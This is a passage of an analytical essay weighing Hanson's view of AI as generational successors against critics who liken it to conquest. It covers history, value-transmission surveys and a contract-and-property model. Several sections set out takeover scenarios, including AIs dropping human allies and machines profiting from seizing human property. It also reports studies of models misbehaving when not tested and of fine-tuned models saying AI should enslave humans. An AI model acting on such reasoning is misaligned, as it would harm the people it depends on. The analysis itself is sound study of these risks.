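Kokotajlo expects AIs to leave people out of their bargains in the same way, even while fighting one another. Early on, each group of AIs might want human allies. But he argues that if AIs keep gaining power relative to people, a human ally will eventually be more of a burden than a help.

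Several Native nations fought on Britain's side in the American War of Independence, but in the peace treaty of 1783 Britain handed their lands to the United States without mentioning the nations. Siam, now Thailand, fared better. It gave up a good deal of territory but stayed independent, partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a border with the other.

In the discussion, a commenter who appears to be Hanson accepts that AIs could become powerful but doubts that they would naturally form a coalition against us. In response to Kokotajlo's comparison of people to horses, the commenter points out that horses didn't build humans and that humans didn't start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

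Kokotajlo answers by imagining that European explorers discover an island, Atlantis, in 1500. Cliffs protect it from invasion, so Europeans can enter only with permission, as traders, servants and slaves. Atlantean law forbids the natives to learn how European technology works, which represents people's inability to keep up with AI. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the natives a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. He finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge, no matter how gradual the change was or how humbly the Europeans began.

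Hawaii is the closest historical parallel to a transition to machine intelligence. Its kings employed Americans and Europeans as advisers and ministers, and foreign planters came to dominate the sugar economy. By 1890 Native Hawaiians were less than half of the population, mostly because of imported diseases. In 1893 a group made up largely of American and European residents overthrew the queen while American marines were ashore. In Egypt, the rulers bought and trained slave soldiers, called mamluks, to defend them, and in 1250 the mamluks took the throne.

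But newcomers who run an economy don't always seize the state. Ethnic Chinese families have owned a large share of private business in several South-East Asian countries for generations, and have more often been attacked than staged coups. By contrast, the planters in Hawaii had foreign troops nearby, and the mamluks were the army. So Hanson is right that starting out in people's service matters, but it seems to matter much less once the servants also control the weapons.

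Hanson prefers another comparison, and *Robin Hanson Asks: Why Not Wait on AI Risk?* quotes him as saying that people have often expressed similar concerns about letting in too many foreigners or giving the young too much freedom to change traditions. But "foreigners" includes both immigrants who join an existing state and settlers who bring their own. People who feared immigrants have mostly been too pessimistic, while people who welcomed settlers often lost their country.

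Conquest is a limited model for AI. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) warned that he was not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. The Spanish conquests he discussed came more than two centuries before industrialization, and epidemics killed far more people than the conquerors did. Conquered peoples could also learn their conquerors' methods, and most eventually regained their independence. Kokotajlo included a ban on such learning in his Atlantis story because he doubts that people could catch up with AI this way.

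### How societies treat the old

Generational turnover has a much better record, though some societies have killed their old people. UIA's *Gerontocide* cites a comparison of some 95 small-scale societies, of which 13 killed infirm elders and 9 abandoned them or left them exposed to the weather. If no society is in both groups, that makes 22, or about 23 per cent. This is a share of societies, so it doesn't show how many old people died this way.

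According to the geographer Jared Diamond, as reported by TED, the practice typically occurs among nomads or in harsh climates with few resources. Nomads have to carry anyone who can't walk, and in a bad winter feeding one more person can endanger the children. Among the Inuit it was rare except during famines, according to iiab.live's *Senicide*. Old people sometimes asked for it, as among the Chukchi of Siberia. *Uncovering the "Hidden" Relationship* (Güth, McMillan and Battegay, 2025), a paper on assisted dying, traces the custom to a judgement that old people no longer contribute to the community, which they may share.

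Supporting the old was a smaller task in such societies than it is today. Only about 10 per cent of people born in them lived past sixty, compared with well over 80 per cent in the United States, according to *Status of Older People*. Some groups still could not, or would not, support their old when food ran short. Rich countries keep far more old people alive because they can easily afford to.

The economists Baker and Jacobsen (2024) model respect for elders as a result of how parents pass on their culture. Parents give their children a taste for it, and the children later give back to them in proportion to how strong that taste became. The model predicts that reverence for the old peaks in societies partway between traditional and modern economies. If the model is right, respect for elders can weaken when the young no longer want what the old can pass on, so it isn't a fixed human instinct.

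Even in peaceful countries, the young don't always treat the old well. *Prevalence of family-based elder abuse and its associated factors in Gandaki Province* cites a review covering 28 countries, which found that about one in six older people living in the community reported abuse. Hanson is right that workers don't kill pensioners for their property, but that is a low standard for good treatment.

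### Whose history survives

All of this evidence comes from a world that the winners' descendants inherited. Every living person's family line survived the spread of farming and every plague and war since. That would be true whether past transitions had wiped out 5 per cent of family lines or 95 per cent, so we can't infer the odds of survival from the survival of our own lines.

To estimate the odds that a person's line survived a transition, we have to count how many of the people alive beforehand left descendants. Ancient DNA helps because geneticists can sample people whose lines died out. Before they could do this, some archaeologists believed that British foragers had mostly taken up farming themselves, but DNA from the foragers' bones showed otherwise. The sample is still incomplete, because most British foragers of the time had funerals that left no remains, and only six genomes represent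 thousands of years.

The evidence on the elderly has a similar gap. Good data on tribal societies from before European colonisation are scarce, and colonisation drastically disrupted them before most anthropologists arrived. The sample of 95 peoples could not include those that had already vanished.

Some biases in the record make the past look worse than it was. Chroniclers write about massacres more than about quiet intermarriage, and colonial officials had reasons to exaggerate the cruelty of the people they ruled. But some groups, such as the last foragers in Kent, left no written account, and I expect that most of the missing testimony would have come from people who did badly.

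### What protected people, and whether it would protect us

Older people within a society have mostly done well, but separate peoples that stood in the way of a stronger one often have not. Family ties, shared institutions and continued usefulness could each explain the difference, but none of them fits every case.

| Older or weaker side | Kind of case | Family ties to the stronger side | Shared institutions | Still useful to the stronger side | What happened |
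| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retired people in rich countries | Turnover | Yes | Yes | Less than before | Most live in safety |
| Infirm elders in some small societies | Turnover | Yes | Yes | No | Relatives or neighbours killed or abandoned some |
| British landowners | Growth transition | Some | Yes | Yes, as owners | Lost power, kept much of their wealth |
| Hand-loom weavers | Growth transition | Few | Yes, but most had no vote | Less and less | Poverty, then other work for their children |
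| Foragers on the lower Rhine and Meuse | Growth transition | Yes, through marriage | Probably some | Probably | About half of local ancestry for millennia |
| Foragers in Britain | Growth transition | Very few | None known | Unknown | Almost no descendants outside western Scotland |
| Native Californians | Conquest | Few | Hardly any | Sometimes, as forced labour | Numbers fell by about 80 per cent |

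Family ties clearly help those who lose power. They seem to have been associated with survival along the Rhine, and most people look after their parents without being legally required to. But the elders whom nomads left behind had children too, so family ties can fail to protect people when food is scarce.

Shared institutions did not make up for prejudice against the Irish during the famine of the 1840s. Ireland had been part of the United Kingdom, the world's leading industrial economy, since 1801 and had about a hundred members in its Parliament, but many in London regarded the Irish as a different and less deserving people. When the potato crop failed, about a million people died.

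Usefulness has kept people alive without making them free, as it did for forced laborers on plantations. Losing it can be fatal for those with nothing else to protect them. For example, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Retired people survive without being useful, but they have savings, votes and children. Workers also expect to be old one day, so they want the custom of supporting retired people to continue. Machines won't have a similar reason to support humans, because they won't expect to become human.

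How the weaker side fares also depends on whether it holds something the stronger side wants. A pension costs a growing economy a modest share of its income, whereas foragers needed whole landscapes to themselves. People in a machine economy might cost little to feed but still take up land, power and water that machines could use.

Today's AI systems fall on the safer side of most of these distinctions. They work inside human institutions, people own them, and they depend on people to build and run their hardware. That supports Hanson's view that they are not invaders. But each of these conditions could lapse as machines become more capable, and AI systems never had family ties to humans. Baker and Jacobsen's exchange between generations would not necessarily help either, because a machine that had already absorbed human culture might need nothing more from living humans.

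Past losers could also move into new kinds of work, which people might not be able to do this time. The man at Dragsholm could take up farming, a weaver's daughter could work in a mill, and a samurai could become an army officer, because the new economy still depended on human labour. People who could no longer match machines at any job would have to live on what they owned or were given, or change themselves into something that could compete, as Moravec advised.

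## How far values move between human generations and from humans to machines

People who lived on what machines gave them would depend heavily on the machines' values. Hanson expects human values to end up very different from ours even without such machines, while his critics think human values change within limits that don't apply to machines. Social scientists have measured how values pass from parents to children for about sixty years. Measurements of AI systems' values are only a few years old and much harder to interpret.

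### Plastic culture and biological bias

The disagreement is clearest in a discussion of Garfinkel's views on who chooses the future. A reader told Garfinkel that Hanson had already written about value drift and shared his view. Garfinkel replied that he disagreed with Hanson's main point, quoting a passage in which Hanson argues that culture already allows people to hold a very wide range of values, with no obvious limits. Hanson adds that genetic engineering would widen the range, and that brain emulations would be at least as flexible as the people they copied. He concludes that machines that took people's jobs wouldn't make value drift much worse.

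Garfinkel answered that human biology creates "at least very strong biases toward certain values", and perhaps hard limits. He added that AI systems need not have the same biases. Another participant said that people of 150,000 years ago, people today and even Hanson's imagined emulations seemed fairly similar on an absolute scale, and asked whether Garfinkel thought human values would drift arbitrarily far if technology stood still. Garfinkel said they certainly would not.

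Hanson gives better evidence for flexibility in *How Plastic Are Values?* (2015), which borrows examples from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Chilli peppers activate a pain channel that also responds to heat, yet about a quarter of the world's adults eat them routinely. Children learn to like chillies without being forced, because they want to be like people they admire. In one experiment, people who had watched someone else appear untroubled by electric shocks had steadier heart rates when they were shocked themselves. Hanson concludes that a lifetime of experience can change much of what people find pleasant, but accepts that there are probably limits.

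Some human traits stay fixed across the same examples. People everywhere seem to copy those with prestige, even though cultures disagree about what earns it. A culture can teach its members to enjoy something painful only if they can feel pain and pleasure and care what their neighbours think of them. If Henrich is right, culture changes what people value by working through an evolved psychology that a machine might not have.

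Katja Grace made a related objection in one of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases. She distinguished instrumental values, which people hold as a means to something else, from a core that has changed little, such as wanting to be happy. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people don't know which of their own goals are fundamental. Someone may not know whether he wants money so that people will like him or wants people to like him so that he can make money. Hanson is probably right that we know little about our own motives, but people can share core values without being able to identify them.

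One of Hanson's blog readers observed that it is easy to convince a human that he is Jesus, but very hard to convince him that he is the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity inside a language model that represented the bridge. When they amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that developers can change a machine's self-image in ways that no upbringing has changed a person's.

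Hanson said that the range of values open to human minds was already "plenty terrifying enough". This claim is more modest than saying the range has no obvious limits, and it's easier to defend, since human cultures have practised slavery, human sacrifice and genocide. But it makes the width of the range less important than where in it the next generation's values are likely to fall, and we have data on that for human children.

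### What children take from their parents

The best-known study began in 1965 with a national sample of 1,669 American high-school seniors. Interviewers questioned the students and, separately, at least one parent of most of them. The separate interviews matter because people asked to recall their parents' opinions tend to overstate how much the family agreed.

Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi published the first results in 1968. They compared parents' and children's answers using a rank correlation, which is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly. The correlation was 0.47 for party allegiance, 0.34 for whether the federal government should integrate schools, 0.29 for prayer in schools, and only 0.05 for whether someone should be free to make a speech against religion.

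The study then followed the students into middle age. *Politics Across Generations* (Jennings, Stoker and Bowers, 2001) compared the students' answers in 1973, 1982 and 1997 with what their parents had said in 1965. By 1997, 636 of the original 1,556 pairs remained. The students' resemblance to their parents declined by their mid-twenties and then faded much more slowly. Reasonably strong traces remained at fifty on subjects where it had started high, such as party and religion. There was little evidence for the popular idea that people turn into their parents later in life.

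In 1997 the researchers also collected questionnaires from 768 of the former students' children. These children resembled their parents about as closely as the former students had resembled theirs, although they had grown up in a very different decade. In both generations, children were more likely to adopt views that their parents expressed clearly and consistently.

None of this evidence shows that children copy their parents' values very closely. If the two generations have the same average opinion and the same spread, and the ordinary correlation between parent and child is 0.5, a parent and child will typically differ by 71 per cent as much as two unrelated people from those generations (the square root of 1 minus 0.5). With a correlation of 0.1, the figure is 95 per cent. According to the American Sociological Association's *More Than Half of ‘Children’ Misperceive or Reject Parents’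 Political Party Affiliations*, more than half of children either get their parents' party wrong or know it and choose differently.

Hanson could take this as support, since parents don't determine their children's politics. But the two generations were quite similar overall in 1965. Children who departed from their parents' views mostly adopted views that other people's parents already held. A society can keep roughly the same mix of values even when many families fail to pass theirs on, because children also learn from teachers, neighbours and friends who grew up in the same society.

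The correlations also don't show a shift that affects everyone equally. If every child were one point less religious than their parent, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Such shifts happen. *How Does Religious Value Similarity Shape Mother-Adult Child Relations Over Time* (He, Suitor and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in religious beliefs between American generations that has grown over the past decade.

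Some of the resemblance is genetic. *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions* cites twin studies in which genetic differences explain about half of the variation in several political attitudes. Heritability measures how far genes explain *differences* between people in one population, so these studies don't prove Garfinkel's biological bias. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, yet the number of fingers has low heritability, because most people with fewer lost them in accidents. Likewise, if biology gives everyone some affection for their children, twin studies won't detect it.

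### How a whole population changes its mind

In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported laws against interracial marriage. Thirty years later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, dropped the question. Either many adults had changed their minds, or younger people with other views had replaced older people who had died.

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tried to tell these processes apart using 183 questions from the same survey. Between 2006 and 2014, groups of people answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. If someone changes their mind after the first interview, their third answer should be closer to their second than to their first. If they have a settled view and their answers only vary around it, the first answer should predict the third as well as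 the second does.

Most questions fitted the pattern of settled views better than that of lasting change. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) then applied a different statistical model to each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 tests. Settled views fitted better in 71 per cent of the tests and lasting change in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. For questions about gender, the settled share was 89 per cent. Only three questions showed lasting change in every group: whether people read a newspaper, whether they went to bars, and whether they had a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it.

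Four years is a short time in which to observe changes in people's views. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running surveys and cites growing evidence that adults change after major life events. Vaisey and Kiley also acknowledge that settled views can shift when circumstances change, and individuals did seem to change their opinions on some gay-rights questions during their surveys.

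If human values change mainly because young adults replace older ones who die, they can change only slowly. Adult life lasts about sixty-two years, from eighteen to eighty, so roughly 1.6 per cent of adults are replaced each year. If 80 per cent of the people dying hold some view and only 20 per cent of new adults do, support falls by about one percentage point a year. Even if all of the dying held it and none of the new adults did, support would fall by only 1.6 points a year. According to Gallup, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2023, or about 1.6 points a year. Replacement alone could have produced that rise only if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every new adult had supported it, so many adults must have changed their minds.

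This speed limit is a problem for Hanson's picture of a future without AI, in which he expects human culture to keep pace with a much faster economy. At today's rate, the economy needs about sixty years to grow sixteenfold, long enough to replace almost every adult. If it doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in one year, and 98 per cent of adults would be the same people. They might change their minds much faster in such a strange world, but the surveys give little reason to expect them to do so sixty times as fast.

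This limit doesn't apply to machines. AI companies replace their main models within a year or two and can retrain one in weeks, so all the AI systems in use could be replaced in the time it takes for about 3 per cent of human adults to be. Even if calendar time matters as little as Hanson thinks, a machine culture that can keep up with a fast economy will diverge from a human culture that can't, though both start with the same values.

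### What AI systems learn from us

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. To predict how a Quaker's diary or a pirate's memoir continues, the model has to learn a good deal about what each writer valued. This gives it wide knowledge of human values, including terrible ones, but doesn't determine which ones it will act on. Developers then train it further to behave as they want.

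Researchers have compared the values of language models with those of people by giving the models surveys written for people. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models about 1,500 questions from Pew opinion polls. Across topics, the gap between the models' answers and those of American demographic groups was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. That year, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic also gave a model questions from surveys of many countries. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries, but they changed when the researchers asked it to answer as someone from elsewhere.

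These results seem to support Hanson. People already live with gaps the size of a party divide, and an alien mind's opinions would presumably differ from ours by more. But the second study also shows that a model can easily produce someone else's opinions. When Hanson argued that ChatGPT already cared about *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, Grace replied that it could briefly pretend to care.

People's answers can differ from their behaviour too. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than nine in ten of those that replied said no. They were answering about an imagined stranger rather than the smiling couple with luggage whom clerks had met at the desk.

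Language models can also be inconsistent for other reasons. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues gave several models a popular political quiz and found that the answers changed with the wording and with how firmly the researchers told the models to choose an option. The answers changed again when the models could write freely. Developers may also have trained a model to answer moral questions carefully without training it much on how to behave when it runs a company's accounts. And a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

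Small amounts of training can also change a model's values a lot. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. There was nothing about ethics in the examples. Afterwards, when asked selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. A programming course seems unlikely to change a student's values this much.

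Hanson bases his account of how machines will come to share our values on a comparison with school. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told Grace that we put children in situations that press them to act as if they had our values, and that they eventually acquire those values. He expects customers' demands to do the same for machines. Carlsmith doubts that this follows, and some of Anthropic's experiments are now relevant to the question.

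*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compares several ways of improving the conduct of older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test situations were quite different from those in the training. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

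Training a model to practise the right behaviour until it sticks, as pupils do in the school Hanson describes, generalised worst. Material explaining why an action is right worked better, perhaps because the model could apply the reasons to new cases. This supports the view that machines can acquire human values, though the result depends more on skilled teaching than on market pressure.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since a method can work impressively in one set of experiments while most attempts achieve less. But someone who hopes machines will inherit our values needs the good result to be the usual one,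 including when machines have far more power than they have in any test.

### Values that follow technology

Garfinkel doubts that changes in values drove history. In his example, the growth transition to farming, people's values changed largely because of how farmers lived. They didn't take up farming because they had become less egalitarian, fonder of slavery or more willing to risk disease.

A commenter replying to Garfinkel gave the example of vegetarianism, which has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even where the climate and crops are similar. Technology doesn't explain this difference in values, which matters a great deal if factory farming causes as much suffering as the commenter thought. Garfinkel agreed that near-random differences between cultures can be important and lasting, but he still gives technology more weight over very long periods. He guesses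 that the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC if technology and the economy had stayed the same.

Hanson mostly agrees with him on this point. He told Grace that his most confident prediction was that our descendants will suit their circumstances. He also thinks that foragers and farmers had different values, and that people have partly returned to forager values as they have grown richer. They still accept hierarchy and orders at work, as farmers did, but at home they prefer travel, art and sexual freedom.

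If he is right about this return, it's evidence for the biological bias Garfinkel describes. Thousands of years of farming pushed people toward farmer values, yet a few centuries of wealth let some forager values return. If human values were perfectly plastic, people would have had no default to return to. Machines have no forager past, so they may have no similar default when the pressures on them change.

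The tendency of values to follow technology is also less reassuring in a machine economy. Farming changed what people valued, but farmers still had to raise children and live in villages, so values that made human life impossible died out with the villages that adopted them. If most work no longer requires humans, the values that do well in the economy won't have to suit human life.

### Hanson's fear of cultural drift

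Hanson has argued that human culture itself is going wrong since April 2024, the date of the first essay listed in *My Culture Posts*. In this argument, he uses "drift" to mean change that has no particular tendency to help a culture survive. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, whose author interviewed Hanson before writing it, quotes his case at length.

Hanson thinks cultures improve much as species do, in that they vary, some die out, and others copy the survivors. This requires enough variety and selection to keep up with how fast cultures change on their own. A few centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and famine, plague or invasion destroyed many that had changed for the worse. Those cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then, among the world's elites, to something close to a single culture. Peace and wealth now let failing cultures survive,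 while activists quickly change basic norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

He compares this with companies, whose cultures tend to decay even though managers can hire, fire and pay people to prevent it. Industries improve mainly because better companies replace worse ones, but a world with one culture has no other culture to replace it.

Falling birth rates are his main evidence that drift has become harmful. He expects population to shrink and innovation to stall within fifty to a hundred years, after which closed and fertile groups such as the Amish would slowly take over. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years. They would reach eight billion in about 290 years if they kept both their growth rate and their customs through fourteen doublings.

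*Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that innovation will stop. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson cites, says his results are not a forecast. The cultural evolution scholars Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson think that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on the number of people. AI could also do the inventing, as Hanson admits, and recent progress in AI makes that look much more likely than he assumed.

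One of Hanson's readers objected that losing a custom matters less if people can work it out again. The most basic wants, such as warmth and food, are in our DNA, and people can rebuild many other values from those and from their surroundings. The objection seems right for rules like which side of the road to drive on, but it is less clear that it holds for whatever makes people want three children.

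Hanson's drift thesis makes his reassurance about machines harder to accept. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, from 2024, he considers the comforting thought that the world has always changed and turned out fine, but rejects it because the present rate of change is close to unprecedented, which is almost the same argument his critics make about AI.

He also thinks that selection, more than good judgement, kept past cultures on course. If so, generational turnover went well for humanity as a whole, but a great many cultures went wrong and disappeared. That offers little reassurance about what will happen to the people and values that exist now.

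In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader asks for whom drift is a problem, since the Amish replacing us would just be selection at work. Hanson replied that we value things about our culture that very different successors would discard, and that Romans who liked their own culture should have wanted to prevent a Christian one from replacing it. This is a good reason to worry, and it applies at least as well to machine successors.

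The thesis does strengthen his claim that our values were never safe in a future without AI. If human culture is failing, that future is worse than it looked, and a future with machines need not be as good to improve on it. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he suggests digital minds might even restore healthy cultural evolution. Companies could copy them so fast that wages would fall to subsistence, and cultures that made mistakes would again die out. He has no strong view on whether cultural variety would rise or fall, and sees no reason for drift to slow down. He still thinks people should accept as much change in digital minds' values as biological humans would have gone through without them, even if it comes sooner.

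*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* is more hopeful about competition among machines, and warns that laws forcing AI to stay aligned with human culture could prevent that competition from curing cultural drift. A reader asked why we would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut us out. This objection is hard to answer because selection among peasant villages favoured customs that kept peasants alive, since no village could survive without them, while selection among digital minds would favour whatever kept those minds running, whether or not it kept humans alive.

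Machine values might also hardly move. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve an AI system's goals almost perfectly. Suppose a system keeps three copies of a file, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, and always goes with the majority. It gets that point wrong only when two copies fail together, about three times in a trillion. A perfect copy of a goal can still lead to odd decisions in new circumstances, but Forethought suggests preserving whole minds that could judge each new case. Human generations have never had an equivalent, since every child has to learn the parents' values from scratch and gets some of them wrong.

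An AI system that cared about its goals would have good reason to use methods that preserve them. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that if alignment is hard, a machine should hesitate to build a smarter successor that might not share its aims. So people who fear that machines' values will drift could be describing a system before it learns to align its successors, and people who fear that machines will fix their values forever could be describing the same system afterwards.

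### A scale for both gaps

To decide whether machines will differ from us more than our grandchildren will, we'd need to measure both gaps in the same units. The obvious method, adding up survey answers, could make either gap look larger.

Suppose a survey has ten questions about everyday matters such as work, marriage and religion, and one about whether the strong may kill the weak for their land. Children differ from their parents by one point on each everyday question and agree with them about killing. A machine differs from the parents by half a point on each everyday question and by one point on killing. The usual way to measure the overall distance is to square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This puts the children 3.2 points from their parents and the machine 1.9. But if the question about killing counts eight times as much as each of the others, the machine's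 distance is slightly greater than the children's.

Someone therefore has to choose the weights, and Hanson sees no principle for choosing them. In Lantz's account, Hanson asks Grace to imagine caring about a particular song. She might not mind losing the song as long as hip hop survived, or losing hip hop as long as there was music, or even losing music as long as people had something equally rich and difficult to enjoy. Losing the song is a large change if she values that song in particular, but no change if she only values having something that rich and difficult to enjoy.

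A survey comparing the values of people and machines would also need questions that mean the same thing to both. Researchers trust human surveys partly because answers to different questions correlate in familiar ways and predict what people do later, such as how they vote. Nobody has shown that a model's answers about honesty predict how it handles a company's money in the way a person's might. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to observe people and machines in the same situations, with something at stake and no sign that anyone was watching, across enough varied tasks that neither could pass by doing well on only a few. They would also have to specify the model and its instructions, because the same model can behave differently under different instructions.

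Even then, existing surveys would be a poor source of questions, because they concentrate on matters that people disagree about. The General Social Survey, for example, stopped asking about interracial marriage once nearly all the disagreement had gone. Garfinkel thinks machines might lack the values that almost all humans share, but surveys mostly omit those values because there was little point in asking humans about them.

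## Whether law, contracts and mutual need would protect the older side

If researchers can't yet measure what machines value, a protection that doesn't depend on those values would help. Hanson thinks ordinary private law could provide one. He bases this on generational turnover in rich countries, where strangers feed and house old people because the old own assets and hold contracts, whether or not the two generations agree on anything else.

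### Paying the young to keep a bargain

Hanson proposed this remedy at the end of his 2012 commentary on Chalmers. It has five steps:

1. People save in midlife, when their capacity is highest, in return for promised resources in old age.
2. They can also leave money on conditions, and so pay younger people to keep up a religion, a custom or some other loyalty after they die.
3. Courts enforce these contracts under the same simple rules as all other contracts.
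4. The young depend on contracts too. If they broke their promises to the old, they would have to worry about which promises would fail next.
5. The young therefore keep the bargain even when they are strong enough to break it.

Money that earns 3 per cent a year above inflation grows about nineteenfold in a century, so even a modest bequest could eventually buy a good deal of loyalty. But courts enforce few such conditions on bequests, because people dislike letting the dead control the living. The bequest half of Hanson's scheme would therefore need new law, though the retirement half already exists.

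Hanson admits that the scheme could fail in some scenarios. He still thinks it is easier and safer than Chalmers's ideal of proving that an AI system and all its successors will always have benign values.

Hanson had made a similar case in 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. They would look for people they liked, low prices and safety from theft, and few would check how the locals answered the World Values Survey. Hanson thinks people should choose their future robots in the same way. While robots are not vastly more capable than us, we should want them to be skilled, law-abiding trading partners. Once they are vastly more capable, we would live among them as retirees, and our savings would buy a comfortable place in a very rich world. This works only if the robots keep the peace with us under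 the same law they use among themselves.

One reader of the post objected that if engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other values as well. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that law is still preferable because outsiders can check whether someone follows a rule much more easily than whether they hold a value. Finding out whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks is already hard, and finding out whether its decisions about those breaks were the best ones by some agreed set of values is virtually impossible. The reply makes an exception for a first AI so powerful that only its programmer has any influence over it, in which case its values would matter most.

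### What Chalmers objected to

Chalmers argued that AI systems far more capable than people might gain more by ignoring Hanson's contracts than people could offer them for honoring them. He also thought the systems might have little reason to respect human law. Both problems come from a gap in power that has no equivalent between old and young people.

He added that everything would then depend on the machines' values and motives. If these were close to ours, machines might want something we have and might care about legal stability, though he thought encounters between invading and indigenous societies made even that doubtful. If the machines' values and motives were very different from ours, we could learn little from evidence about how humans respond to contracts. Anyone who followed Hanson's advice would still have to make sure that machines' values fell within an acceptable range, and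 Hanson had proposed relying on law partly to avoid that task.

Hanson can answer the first objection fairly well. Retired people also have little work to offer that anyone would pay for, and they live on what they already own. When machines begin to take over the economy, people will own nearly all the land, company shares and patents. Someone who owns part of a chip factory needs no skill to collect the dividends. But ownership is only a claim that other people agree to honour, so this answer makes the second objection more important.

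He answers that machines would respect property because they need to deal with one another. Millions of machines with different goals and similar capacity would want loans, leases and supply contracts, and our weakness wouldn't make those any less useful to them. Chalmers's objection doesn't address this argument. A sudden takeoff would defeat the argument, though, because a single dominant system would have nobody else to make contracts with. Machines might also keep good contract law for themselves and exclude us from it, as slaveholding societies excluded slaves.

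In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi suggests a more personal reason for machines not to exclude us. He argues that even when seizing someone's property would be easy, everyone fears being next if the practice becomes normal. Machines may well expect to become obsolete, much as workers expect to grow old, because AI companies replace their main models so often. A model that helped take obsolete humans' savings would set a precedent that its successors could use against it.

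This reason is weaker for a machine that can keep upgrading itself. Assadi thinks even machines that never become obsolete might leave human property alone. He discusses them with the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), along with what would happen if machines suddenly became much better at coordinating. This possibility is worrying because machines that could reliably agree to rob only humans would have little reason to fear being robbed next.

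### When seizure would pay

The older side's protection depends heavily on whether machines could single us out, as a simple example shows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. The older side no longer works but owns property that earns a share of the output. Each year the younger side can honour this claim or seize the property and keep the income from then on.

After a seizure, members of the younger side trust contracts less, so they spend more on guards and turn down deals they would once have made. Suppose they lose 4 units a year this way, leaving them with 96 in total. They then gain from seizure only if the older side was receiving more than 4 units a year.

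Suppose instead that the younger side sees the victims as a special case, so its members' fear depends on how much property was seized. For each unit they seize, they lose half a unit through reduced trust. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Older side's share of output | Yearly gain from seizure | Net result if lost trust always costs 4 | Net result if lost trust costs half of what was seized |
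| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 per cent | 20 | +16 | +10 |
| 5 per cent | 5 | +1 | +2.5 |
| 1 per cent | 1 | −3 | +0.5 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 | −3.9 | +0.05 |

If the younger side would lose the same amount from broken trust however much it took, the older side becomes safer as its share of the economy falls towards zero, because the gain from robbing it eventually falls below that loss. This supports Hanson's view. A small share could also be plenty to live on, since 0.1 per cent of an economy a thousand times the size of today's would equal all of today's world output. The dangerous period would come earlier, while people still owned a lot but could no longer defend it.

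If the cost of seizure shrinks along with the property, seizure is profitable at every share, but the gain falls as the share does. At 0.1 per cent, almost any fixed cost, such as that of organising the seizure, would wipe out the gain. Owning so little therefore gives the older side slight protection even here, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

The example leaves out several things that could make seizure more tempting, such as the possibility that trust recovers. If trust recovers after ten years, and the younger side discounts future income at 5 per cent a year, it loses only 39 per cent as much as it would if trust never recovered. The older side is then safe only if its share is below about 1.5 per cent, instead of 4 per cent.

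Another problem is that the machines that gain from a seizure may not be the ones that suffer the losses. Suppose one group of machines has a tenth of the younger side's income and therefore bears a tenth of the loss from reduced trust, or 0.4 units. It could seize the last 1 per cent of output that humans own and gain 0.6 units overall, although machines as a whole would lose 3. The other machines would have good reason to stop it. Hanson's remedy thus requires machine police and courts willing to act against machines on behalf of humans.

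The older side's share also has to include what its land is worth to machines. A village that earns almost nothing might sit on an ideal site for a power station. If we counted only the villagers' income, they would seem too poor to rob, but machines would gain a valuable site by taking their land.

### How promises to the old have held up

As generations have replaced one another, governments have kept some promises to the old for many decades. The United States was still paying a Civil War pension in 2020, to a veteran's daughter who received $73.13 a month. Social Security, the country's main public pension, has paid monthly benefits without a break since 1940.

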